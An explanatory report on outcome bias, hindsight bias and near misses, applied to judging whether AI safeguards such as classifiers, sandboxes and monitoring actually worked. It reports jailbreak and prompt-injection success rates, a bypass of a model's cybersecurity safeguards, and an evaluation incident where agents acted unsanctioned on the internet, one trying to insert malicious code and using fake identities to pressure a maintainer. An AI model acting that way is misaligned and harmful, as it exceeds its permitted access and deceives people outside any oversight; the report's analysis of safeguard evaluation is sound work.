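# Outcome bias in judging whether an AI safety measure worked

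## What it means to say that a safeguard worked

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing relevant to what the decision maker knew. For example, a driver who runs a red light made a bad decision even if they get home safely. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) found across five experiments that people rated decisions more highly when they happened to turn out well, even when those people said the result should not count.

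Judgments about AI safety invite the same mistake. Observers might conclude that a powerful AI model's protective measures worked because a year passed after its release without a disaster, or that they failed because the model did some damage. Either conclusion may be correct, but the outcome alone is weak evidence for it. Nobody may have attacked a weak measure, and a sound one may have failed in the one case in a thousand that its designers had knowingly accepted. In this report, a "safeguard" is anything that a developer or user of an AI system does to prevent or limit harm from it.

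### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Decision analysts set the result aside and grade decision quality, which is how good a choice was given the information, probabilities and stakes at the time. Baron and Hershey quote the analyst Ward Edwards, who called every real decision a bet and held that its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

Hindsight bias is a related error. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, use the term for people's tendency to think, once they know an outcome, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. In their hypothetical example, a voter gives Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008, then after his victory in November puts the August chance at 80% or more.

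Hindsight bias and outcome bias affect different parts of a judgment. Suppose engineers estimate a 5% chance that an AI system will get out of its test environment, and it gets out. A reviewer who then insists the chance was clearly 50% shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 5% and agrees that the engineers had good grounds for it, but still rates their decision lower because of the escape, shows outcome bias. A reviewer can show both, and Baron and Hershey expected the two together to distort real evaluations more than either would alone.

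Results can still be useful evidence, and Baron and Hershey allow them two proper uses. A judge who cannot see what the decision maker knew may treat a bad result as a hint that the decision was poor. People can also learn something about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. The first use matters for AI because developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers. An outsider who hears of an accident therefore has some reason to suspect poor preparation. It becomes outcome bias if the result still affects the outsider's judgment once the relevant facts are known.

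### The main safeguards on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. In safety training, developers reward a model for responses that people rate as helpful and harmless, and train it on hostile prompts so that it learns to refuse them. Classifiers are smaller automated systems that check a model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring means watching a model's actions, its users or its written reasoning for signs of trouble, either live or afterwards. Sandboxing confines an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools) to a closed computing environment, so that it cannot act directly on the world outside. Access limits restrict who may use a model or its riskier abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), for instance, in June 2026 the company released the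 same underlying model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small number of trusted partners in defensive cybersecurity.

None of these safeguards is dependable alone. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block many innocent ones, and users find "jailbreaks", phrasings that get past the safeguards. Attackers can also use prompt injection, feeding a model inputs designed to circumvent its safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that prompt injection attackers given ten tries succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025.

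Developers therefore stack safeguards, which they call defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, assigns sandboxes to research, alignment tests and close monitoring to internal use, and protection against misuse to public release. Stacking is good engineering, but it makes it harder to tell which safeguards worked, because when nothing goes wrong, any of several layers may have prevented harm, or none of them.

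### Three questions in one

"Did it work?" runs together three questions:

- Was adopting the safeguard reasonable at the time?
- Does the safeguard lower risk on average?
- Did it stop this particular event?

Whether adoption was reasonable is a question of decision quality, so it depends only on what people could have known at the time: the tests they had run, the attacks they knew of, the alternatives and their price. Roese and Vohs point out that many legal systems hold defendants to the same standard. They describe a malpractice case in which a doctor sees an unmistakable tumour on a recent X-ray and argues that a colleague should have seen it on an earlier, apparently clean one. The recent X-ray is very useful for treating the patient but not for judging whether the colleague was careless.

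By contrast, later evidence is useful for estimating average risk. Researchers compare how often harm follows with and without the safeguard over many attempts. A single incident adds one observation to that comparison.

Saying that a safeguard stopped a particular event means claiming that harm would have followed without it, which nobody can observe. Even knowing the safeguard's average effect exactly only partly settles that claim. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) illustrates this with an imagined trial in which 30 of every 100 people who take aspirin for a headache recover, against 12 of every 100 who do not. Aspirin helps on average, but the trial does not establish whether it cured Ann, who took one and recovered. Suppose 100 people like Ann take aspirin and 30 recover. If the 12 who would have recovered anyway are all among those 30, aspirin made the difference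 for the other 18, or 60% of the recoveries. If none of the 12 are among them, because aspirin somehow prevented their recovery, it made the difference for all 30. The trial data fit both extremes, so the probability that aspirin cured Ann is between 60% and 100%.

The same reasoning applies to a filter on an AI model as to the pill. Suppose 40 of every 100 attacks fail without a filter because the attackers make mistakes, and 70 of every 100 fail with one. If the filter never helps an attacker, it made the difference in 30 of the 70 failures, or about 43%. The filter lowers risk considerably, but if nothing else is known about a given failed attack, it more likely than not would have failed anyway. Evidence about the steps between the filter and the failure can narrow this uncertainty. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) develops this approach for chains of causes. For a filter,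 the evidence might be a log entry recording that it blocked the request.

The answers differed in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models in July 2026. In ten of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

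Judged by that result, the safeguards worked. But AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' classifiers, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. It had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models. That judgment may have been reasonable at the time, but by its own account AISI did not revisit it quickly enough as models became more capable.

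The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates sandboxing as an effective way to limit the harm an agent can do, but that rating describes how sandboxing performs on average. In this event no agent tried to break out, so the sandbox's ability to contain them was not tested. The agents acted through the internet connection that AISI had given them. The project's maintainer, who had no connection to the exercise and was not part of AISI's plan, kept the malicious code out. It is far less clear whether human reviewers would reliably catch such an agent, and AISI writes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July and staff ended all the runs within an hour, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July.

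### Four cases

Leaving aside who deserves credit, a safeguard may be strong or weak, and harm may or may not follow, which gives four cases. Mark Otto, a retired US government statistician, sets out a grid of such cases for decisions in general in the Amstat News column *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (2026). The labels below are his, and the examples are invented.

| | No harm follows | Harm follows |
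|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguard | Deserved win. A developer tests a classifier against thousands of hostile prompts before release. Hundreds of attackers then try their luck, and the classifier blocks them. | Bad beat. A bank confines its agent to a well-tested sandbox. A flaw that no security researcher had yet found lets the agent out, and it deletes customer records. |
| Weak safeguard | Dumb luck. A start-up protects its coding assistant with a list of forbidden words. Nobody with bad intentions tries the product in its first year. | Just deserts. A clinic lets an agent edit patient files and assigns nobody to read the logs. In the second week the agent overwrites drug doses. |

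Amstat News' columnist recommends reading such a table by row, though people tend to read it by column, which groups the bank with the clinic and the start-up with the careful developer. He regards dumb luck as the most damaging cell because the reward comes before anyone notices the flaw, so people repeat the flawed process. Dumb luck can also be hard to tell from the cell above it. Otto recalls a dry year with few ducks when a wildlife team followed its model's surprising recommendation to allow a generous hunting season. The team later learned that none of the regulators downstream had used the full allowance. He leaves open whether the decision was good or the regulators' restraint had made up for a bad one.

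A developer can have good reasons to adopt a weak safeguard if the best tests available at the time made it look stronger than it was, so the rows do not show whether adoption was reasonable.

A weak safeguard can look good with very little luck. Suppose ten companies install a filter that stops half of all attacks, and each company faces one attack. About five of them will have a spotless record, though their filter is no better than the one at the other five. If no attacks come, all ten will have a spotless record. The record also depends on exposure, the number of times the safeguard is tested. A far better filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 will let through about ten if it faces a thousand. Anyone who ranks the two filters by counting incidents will probably prefer the worse one.

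### What hangs on the verdict

The verdict on a safeguard determines whether its owner keeps, relaxes or abandons it, and whether others copy it. AISI kept its open internet access from one generation of models to the next, and people have little reason to reconsider such a choice when tests are uneventful. AISI describes its configuration as common practice in frontier AI evaluations, and an organisation that copies a practice because it has done no harm elsewhere may be copying one that avoided harm only by luck.

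Evidence about a safeguard itself is a much better reason to change it than the absence of a known attack since launch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked almost all biology queries, knowing that most were innocent, because the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company later loosened its biology classifier by rewriting the rules, taking comments from experts, and retraining it. The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In its tests, the number of biology-related requests diverted to a less capable model fell by about 85%.

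Bad news can bias judgments of a safeguard as much as good news can. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and after the US government learned of the report it imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all users. It then trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. The company had an obvious interest in that finding, but it is relevant because the safeguards should be judged by how much danger the bypass added. A single bypass could not settle that question, since Anthropic had said at launch that no model was likely to be fully proof against jailbreaks.

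A developer could scrap a sound safeguard after one accident that no affordable alternative would have prevented. To avoid that, the developer would have to look up what it expected of the safeguard at the time of adoption, including how often it expected failures. Bengio and colleagues report that even leading firms with formal safety frameworks often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documentation.

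## How knowing the outcome changes the rating of a decision

People who rate a decision lower after it ends badly are not necessarily biased, because the bad ending may have taught them something about the decision. To rule out that possibility, Baron and Hershey sorted the facts bearing on a decision into three classes. Actor information is what only the decision maker knows when deciding. Judge information is what only the person rating the decision knows when rating it. Joint information is what both of them know. Suppose a developer tests a model and then releases it. The test results are actor information if the developer keeps them private and joint information if it publishes them. An accident after the release is judge information, since the developer could not have known of it when deciding.

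Earlier experiments let subjects treat the outcome as a clue to what information was available to the decision maker. In a 1981 experiment that Baron and Hershey describe, nurses read about a colleague's lapse, such as leaving a bed rail down. Whether the patient then fell out of bed affected how responsible they held the colleague. But the nurses may have inferred from the fall that the patient was restless, which the colleague should have noticed.

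Baron and Hershey wrote cases that gave subjects the probability and a short description of every possible result, and made clear that the decision maker knew nothing more. Subjects therefore could not learn anything more about the decision from its outcome. If they still rated the same decision higher when it ended well, they were showing outcome bias.

### The five experiments

In Experiment 1, twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to -3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking that went into each decision. One case concerned a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician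 decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and -0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated decisions an average of 0.70 points higher when the outcome was a success.

That figure probably understates the effect. Every student rated both versions of each case, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it, even though Baron and Hershey spaced the versions well apart. Students rated the two versions equally in 46% of the pairs, rated the success higher in 44%, and rated the failure higher in only 9%.

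Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count when rating a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven showed the bias too. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had, on average, given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Subjects judging a medical case could suspect that the doctor knew more than the description included, so Experiment 3 used gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a new scale from -30 to 30, forty subjects rated the choice of the gamble at 7.5 when he won and -6.5 when he lost. The result of the option he turned down also affected their ratings. When he took the safe $200, they rated his choice at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won. By the same logic, a developer that delays a model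 for extra safety tests will look worse if a rival skips the tests and comes to no harm.

In Experiment 4, subjects who said the outcome should not count still rated decisions higher after a good result. The difference was small, at 2.9 points on a scale from -30 to 30. They also expected physicians whose decisions had turned out well to be more competent in future, by 3.4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The analysis left out the relevant ratings from all other subjects, in case they took "bad decision" to mean a decision with a bad result. The cases also stated that the deciding physician never carried out the procedure, so a death could not reflect on that physician's skill in performing it.

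In Experiment 5, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a fellow student choosing between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them, with a red card winning each of them $20. One deck was ordinary, with 26 red cards and 26 black. Nobody knew the mixture in the other, the mystery deck. In two of the four versions, the fellow student drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching made more sense after a black card, which suggested that the mystery deck was short of red cards, than after a red one. So the student who lost both times had chosen better than the one who won both times, but the subjects preferred the winner. After two wins, 13 became more willing to let the other student decide for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less.

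### A larger replication

Twenty students are too few to measure the size of an effect precisely. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, then repeated part of Experiment 1 with 692 people recruited online. They used only the heart operation, and they changed the design so that each participant read a single version and couldn't compare the success with the death or copy an earlier answer. This is also closer to real life, where a reviewer sees only the outcome that occurred.

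The effect was large. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when the patient died. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps were 1.10 standard deviations for the physician and 0.77 for the patient. The new design probably explains part of the increase over 1988. Aiyer and colleagues also had participants answer questions about the case before rating the decision, including whether the operation had worked, and they acknowledge that this may have drawn extra attention to the outcome. No group rated the decision without learning the result, so it is unclear from this study whether success raised the ratings or death lowered them.

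Most of Baron and Hershey's students said that outcomes should not count, but most participants in Aiyer and colleagues' replication said that they should, with averages between 4.1 and 4.5 on a five-point scale. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their rating. It is harder to call people biased for breaking a rule they do not accept, so the charge against them has to rest on Baron and Hershey's argument that the result carried no information about the choice. That argument seems sound for this case, because everyone knew the risk was 8%. The only 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count also rated the decision higher after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96), though with so few people the size of that gap is quite uncertain.

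Participants in the replication also held the decision maker more responsible for a success (6.0 out of 7) than for a death (5.5). This is surprising because in a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster, which Baron and Hershey discuss, people held a driver more responsible for an accident when the damage was worse. People evidently distinguish responsibility from decision quality, so a study of one is a poor guide to the other.

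### Why the result affects the rating

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that bad results often follow from bad decisions, but people may learn this as a rigid rule and keep applying it even when they already have all the facts. Some subjects in Experiment 4 and its pilot openly defended the rule. Others seemed to think of luck as a lasting trait, including one who wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

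Another explanation is that the result draws attention to some arguments and away from others. When a patient dies in surgery, the risk of death seems a stronger objection to operating, though the death doesn't change how large the risk was. To test this explanation, Baron and Hershey had 41 subjects in their Experiment 2 rate both the decisions and the importance of arguments for and against them. When a physician's decision to operate turned out well, subjects gave more weight to the arguments in its favour. They showed no such shift when the patient decided, or in cases about a diagnostic test, though they showed outcome bias in both. Baron and Hershey could not explain the difference and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the bias.

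The replication by Aiyer and colleagues offers another hint that attention matters. They sorted the reasons participants gave for their ratings. Some raised ethical concerns, mostly that the patient, not the physician, should have made the choice. That objection is equally valid whether the man lives or dies, but among participants judging the physician, 29 of 175 raised such concerns after a death and 16 of 177 after a success. Reviewers of an AI incident may likewise find faults that were there all along and that nobody would have mentioned if the incident hadn't happened.

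Knowing the outcome can also change how likely people think it was. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of a situation and asked them how likely various endings were. He told some of them the ending and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They gave that ending a higher probability than people who had not been told it. This hindsight bias can affect the rating of a decision indirectly, because a bad ending that seems to have been likely all along makes the decision look reckless. Baron and Hershey tried to prevent this by stating the probabilities, so that only a direct effect of the outcome would remain. They concede that this may not have fully worked, since a subject who reads that the patient died may stop believing the stated 8% risk. That would still be a bias unless the subject had a good reason for disbelief.

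Aiyer and colleagues suggest that the bias may also come from beliefs about what other people would choose. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think that most people would have chosen the operation. In an exploratory analysis, this belief accounted for about 15% of the variance in the bias. Beliefs about responsibility and about whether outcomes should count did not help explain it.

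Outside the laboratory, all of these explanations can apply at once. Reviewers of a new AI safeguard aren't told its true failure rate, so their estimate of it can change more after an accident than a subject's belief in the stated 8%.

### Doctors, jurors and coaches

In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) tested whether 112 practising anaesthetists would show the bias when reviewing work in their own field. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed under anaesthesia, covering eight recognised classes of complication. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the severity of the injury, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or the reverse. The anaesthetists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

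When Caplan and colleagues changed an injury from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. Changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs.

These cases are weaker evidence of outcome bias than judgments about a roulette wheel, because a summary of an operation leaves things out, and a reviewer might reasonably take a permanent injury as a sign that the team reacted slowly. But a reviewer who had too few facts to decide could have answered "impossible to judge". The cases are also much more like the review of an AI incident, in which experts read a written account that already includes the outcome.

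Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied a decision about a precaution. They had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a half-hour recording with slides. About a third heard a planning hearing in which a city had to decide whether to pay an operator to watch a new drawbridge through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so this group was told to hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

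The other students acted as jurors in a trial and heard almost the same testimony, except that the city had not hired the operator, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and the flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to consider only what the city could have known when it decided. At the hearing, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while at the trial, 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. Kamin and Rachlinski had about half of the jurors warned about hindsight and asked to imagine other ways events could have gone. This made almost no difference, as 14 of the 25 warned jurors found the city liable, compared with 15 of the other 26.

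Reasonable people could disagree about the 10% question based on the evidence. A witness testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, but never the height of the new bridge. But Kamin and Rachlinski assigned students to the two settings at random, so differences of opinion should not by themselves produce such a gap. The setting might have contributed, because a trial, unlike a planning meeting, encourages people to look for someone to blame.

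Kamin and Rachlinski attribute the gap to hindsight bias, and the jurors did give higher estimates of the chance of a flood. But the data allow another explanation, as both researchers acknowledge. Jurors who held the city liable put the yearly chance at 17.8% on average, and students at the hearing who wanted an operator put it at 15.9%, which is not a significant difference. Students who took the city's side also gave similar estimates in the two settings, 6.5% and 7.0%. So some jurors may have found the city at fault because of outcome bias, then picked a number above 10% to justify that verdict. Similarly, a reviewer who declares after an AI incident that the danger was obvious may have based the verdict on an estimate of the risk, or may have reached the verdict first and chosen an estimate to fit.

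Baron and Hershey tested only how people judge other people's decisions. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) studied how professionals react to their own. Basketball coaches choose a starting line-up for each game and can change it for the next. A heavy defeat is a fair reason to change it, but a one-point defeat is little more reason than a one-point win, because such a small margin is mostly luck. Price explains in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that teams that win by one point and teams that lose by one point have nearly identical records over the five games before and after.

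The coaches still reacted to the difference. In data from more than 20,000 NBA games, they were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to Price. BYU's *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, an announcement from the researchers' university, gives the rates as about a third after narrow losses and a quarter after narrow wins, which implies a larger jump. Coaches also responded to how well the opposing team shot its free throws, which they could hardly influence and an unbiased coach would ignore. When opponents made 80% of these shots instead of 70%, a coach was only about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters.

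Such changes seem to do harm, and Lefgren and colleagues estimated from a model that they lead to about one extra loss per team each season. Platt also describes narrow winners as complacent. In this respect, a narrow win is much like a near miss, an event that could well have ended in serious harm but did not, partly by chance. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the NBA result and found the same pattern in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, although it had weakened over time in some cases.

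The coaches themselves may not have been biased. Clubs often sack coaches after a run of losses, so a coach who knew that a defeat was bad luck might still change the line-up to show the owners some response. The bias would then lie with the owners. Similarly, a safety team under pressure from executives, journalists or regulators after an incident might replace a sound safeguard that it still believed in.

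### Blame and moral luck

Some people may rate a decision lower after a bad result because they are thinking about blame. Baron and Hershey quote Antoine Arnauld, who complained in 1662 that people fail to discriminate "between misfortune and guilt". But Baron and Hershey do not object to punishing people more severely for worse consequences, because courts usually struggle to find out what a defendant knew, and the size of the harm is some clue to the degree of negligence. Even when the facts are clear, a general rule of punishing worse consequences more severely may set clearer precedents for others.

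Philosophers disagree about whether results can change what a person deserves. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in a pair of papers in 1976. In Nagel's best-known example, a drunk driver swerves onto the pavement. The driver is reckless even if nobody is there, but most people blame the driver far more for killing a pedestrian. Yet most people also believe that nobody deserves blame for what they cannot control, and the driver does not control whether a pedestrian is there. One can either give up the principle about control or treat the extra blame as a mistake.

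*No Luck for Moral Luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) questions whether people really hold two conflicting views, that luck should not affect blame and that an unlucky agent deserves more of it. The great majority of participants who compared a lucky and an unlucky agent judged them equally blameworthy. When each participant considered only one agent, the unlucky one received more blame, which Kneer and Machery traced to different beliefs about how probable the harm had been. In direct comparison, only judgments about punishment still depended strongly on the outcome. This suggests that much of the extra blame comes from hindsight bias rather than a considered moral view. A reviewer of a real accident, like the participants who considered one agent, sees only one outcome.

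Safeguards can be judged without settling the dispute. A legislature could make AI developers pay for all the harm their systems cause, however careful they were, to give them a strong incentive to prevent it. A developer could then owe damages for an accident even if its choice of safeguard was reasonable.

### When a result is fair evidence

Outside the laboratory, people judging a decision almost never have all the relevant information, which limits what the experiments can prove about ordinary life. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, asked when judging by results is justified. According to Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, they criticized other research in the field for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias. Lipshitz answered that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without deciding whether it is a bias.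 He also accused Hershey and Baron of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that it rained because the street is wet and rain makes streets wet. The probabilistic version would be that good decisions usually turn out well, so a decision that turned out well was probably good.

An invented example shows how far each side is right. Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 AI developers, 100 of them careless. In a given year, 10% of the careless developers and 2% of the careful ones have a serious incident, so 10 careless developers and 18 careful ones do. If the regulator knows only that a developer had an incident, the chance that it is careless is 10 in 28, or about 36%. Lipshitz's warning holds, because most developers with an incident were careful, even though carelessness makes an incident five times as likely. But the incident is still evidence of carelessness,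 since it raises the chance from 10% to about 36%. A year without an incident is much weaker evidence, because it lowers the chance only from 10% to about 9%.

The regulator can use the incident here as a substitute for facts it lacks. Suppose one of the 28 developers then opens its records, which show thorough tests, a well-founded risk estimate and a sensible comparison of alternatives. The regulator can now judge the decision from those records, and lowering the developer's rating further because of the incident would be outcome bias. The same applies to praise. AISI has published its reasons for leaving internet access open in July 2026, so the absence of harm afterwards adds very little to an assessment of those reasons.

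An outside evaluator who cannot see a lab's private information may infer something about the lab's care from its results, provided that careless developers have such results more often than careful ones. If a flaw in a widely used cloud service exposed every developer's systems alike, the exposure is not evidence about any one developer's care. The inference deserves more weight when the lab has refused to share its tests. Baron and Hershey consider results especially useful when decision makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators, as a lab often does when it explains its own accident. An evaluator may discount the explanation if there is a specific reason to doubt it, such as a conflict with earlier statements, but the accident alone is a poor reason to disbelieve a documented estimate that the risk was small.

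An evaluator can also learn from results about the safeguard itself, apart from the care that went into choosing it. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards. A player learns something from each draw if the deck's mixture is unknown, but nothing from an ordinary deck with each card replaced, because the player already knows the mixture. A new safeguard is like the unknown deck, so its first few failures deserve close attention. Once a filter has missed about 1% of attacks across thousands of realistic tests, one more miss is no reason to think worse of it.

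According to *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, judges must often decide whether an outcome is evidence of the quality of the decision that led to it, and they do so "in a scattershot fashion". Evaluators of AI systems could be more consistent by writing down which facts about the developer's decision they are missing before they read how an incident ended.

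## Why a narrow escape is read as a success

A near miss ends without serious harm, so people who judge by outcomes tend to count it as a success. But it also exposes a fault that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Engineers Ireland, a professional body, cites an example from the management researcher Catherine Tinsley, in which drivers repeatedly complained that their cars had accelerated out of control. The fault was present each time, but the other conditions for a fatal crash were missing until 2009, when they all occurred together and a fatal crash followed.

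Tinsley holds that near misses precede many, if not most, man-made disasters, and that organisations often fail to learn from them. This does not show that most near misses lead to disaster, because people look for warning signs after a disaster and seldom count the ones that no disaster followed. Even so, a near miss gives an organisation a chance to find a fault without suffering a disaster.

### The lucky project manager

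Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, proposed that organisations waste this chance because they judge near misses to be successes and so feel safer. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a fictional manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. Pressed for time, the manager had skipped a peer review and had not investigated a possible design flaw.

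Participants read one of three endings. In the success, the spacecraft worked. In the near miss, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft happened to be at a favourable angle to the Sun and could still send back its data. In the failure, the angle was unfavourable and NASA lost the mission.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after the failure. The NASA participants did this too, although they knew far more about space missions than the students did.

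The manager made the same decisions in all three stories, so someone grading decision quality should give the same mark, probably a low one, every time. Similar ratings for the success and the near miss are consistent with that. The mistake is rating the failure lower than the near miss, because the only difference between them was the position of the Sun. The near miss also proved that the flaw was real. A manager who gets the usual praise anyway has little reason to fix it, and the managers of the next mission have little reason to avoid the same shortcuts.

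### Felt risk and calculated risk

Dillon and Tinsley distinguish calculated risk, which a person works out from the available figures, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. A near miss can lower felt risk without changing calculated risk.

Dillon and Tinsley tested this with a computer simulation in which students operated a Mars rover and earned money according to how they ran the mission. Driving in bad weather got the rover to its goal sooner but could wreck its wheels. According to the paper's accompanying materials, the students received data on wheel failures, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt less at risk, though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability that the wheels would fail.

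Earlier safe drives are evidence of lower risk, so they could justify some of the extra risk taken by the students who read about them. How much they justify depends on what the students already knew. Suppose engineers have driven test rovers through 100 storms and the wheels failed in 20 of them. Three more drives without a failure lower the estimate from 20% to 20 in 103, or about 19.4%. Such a small change would justify a different decision only for someone who was almost undecided. Dillon and Tinsley considered whether this kind of updating explained their results and concluded that it did not. They suspect that people calculate a probability by following rules but form a feeling of danger by association, and that a memory of getting through safely is reassuring.

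In a later article, *Close encounters*, Dillon says the change is in how people perceive the danger or consequences of an event, and again says that their assessment of its likelihood does not drive their behaviour. If that is right, giving people accurate probabilities will not be enough to correct the bias. A safety team could agree that an agent still has the same 5% chance of escaping its sandbox as it had before last month's narrow escape, but ask for fewer precautions because an escape now seems less terrible.

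The effect also appears when people decide about their own homes. *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found that people who knew of an earlier near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. In a second study, about hurricane evacuation, the effect remained when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that professional risk experts, like members of the public, behaved less protectively.

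### A disaster avoided or a disaster that almost happened

People can draw opposite lessons from the same escape. After a hurricane, a homeowner may remember that the house stood, or that a tree fell where the children usually play. Dillon calls an escape a resilient near miss if it makes people think the system is robust, and a vulnerable near miss if it makes them think it is fragile. The names describe how people interpret the escape, so a resilient near miss may have been pure luck.

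Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of later hazards and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with varying real experience of such hazards.

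In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants facing a hurricane about an earlier near miss with no bad consequences, others about one with conspicuous bad consequences, and a third group nothing about earlier storms. Participants who heard about the harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those in either other group.

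In the 2015 experiment, the type of near miss changed how optimistic participants were but not their general willingness to take risks, and that optimism helped to explain their decisions. Someone who is normally cautious could therefore still relax after a narrow escape.

Studies of real events are less consistent. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* found that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire but intended to take more precautions. They may not have acted on those intentions, but the result suggests that people who feel safer don't always do less. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter* cites some research in which near misses made farmers more careful and some in which near misses made them feel more in control. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of people in South Carolina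 who had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which missed them. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in whether they left for Hurricane Fran later in the same season.

These results fit the idea that interpretation matters, but almost any result would fit if researchers decided only afterwards how people had interpreted an event. The experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers chose in advance what to emphasise. However, they mostly measured single choices by individuals, while organisations make the same choice repeatedly.

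### How NASA got used to foam strikes

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such repeated choices in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals in its booster rockets had failed to hold back hot gas, and engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Vaughan looked beyond the common explanation that managers were under pressure to launch on schedule. She also found that knowledge was scattered across closed-off parts of NASA, and that people minimised, explained away or dismissed unwelcome test results. She called this treatment of test results the normalisation of deviance.

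Space shuttle engineers notice something the design does not allow and formally recognise it as a danger. They study it, find reasons to think it is tolerable, and officially accept the risk. The shuttle then flies and returns safely. At the next review, that safe return is one of the reasons to accept the same problem, or a slightly worse one, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to break a rule knowingly, because each review changes what counts as normal only a little.

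NASA repeated the cycle with the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original requirements prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could hit the orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, because its heat shield was fragile. But debris damaged the heat shield on the first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles. In 1983 a large piece came off the bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near the struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. The orbiter returned safely and technicians repaired it.

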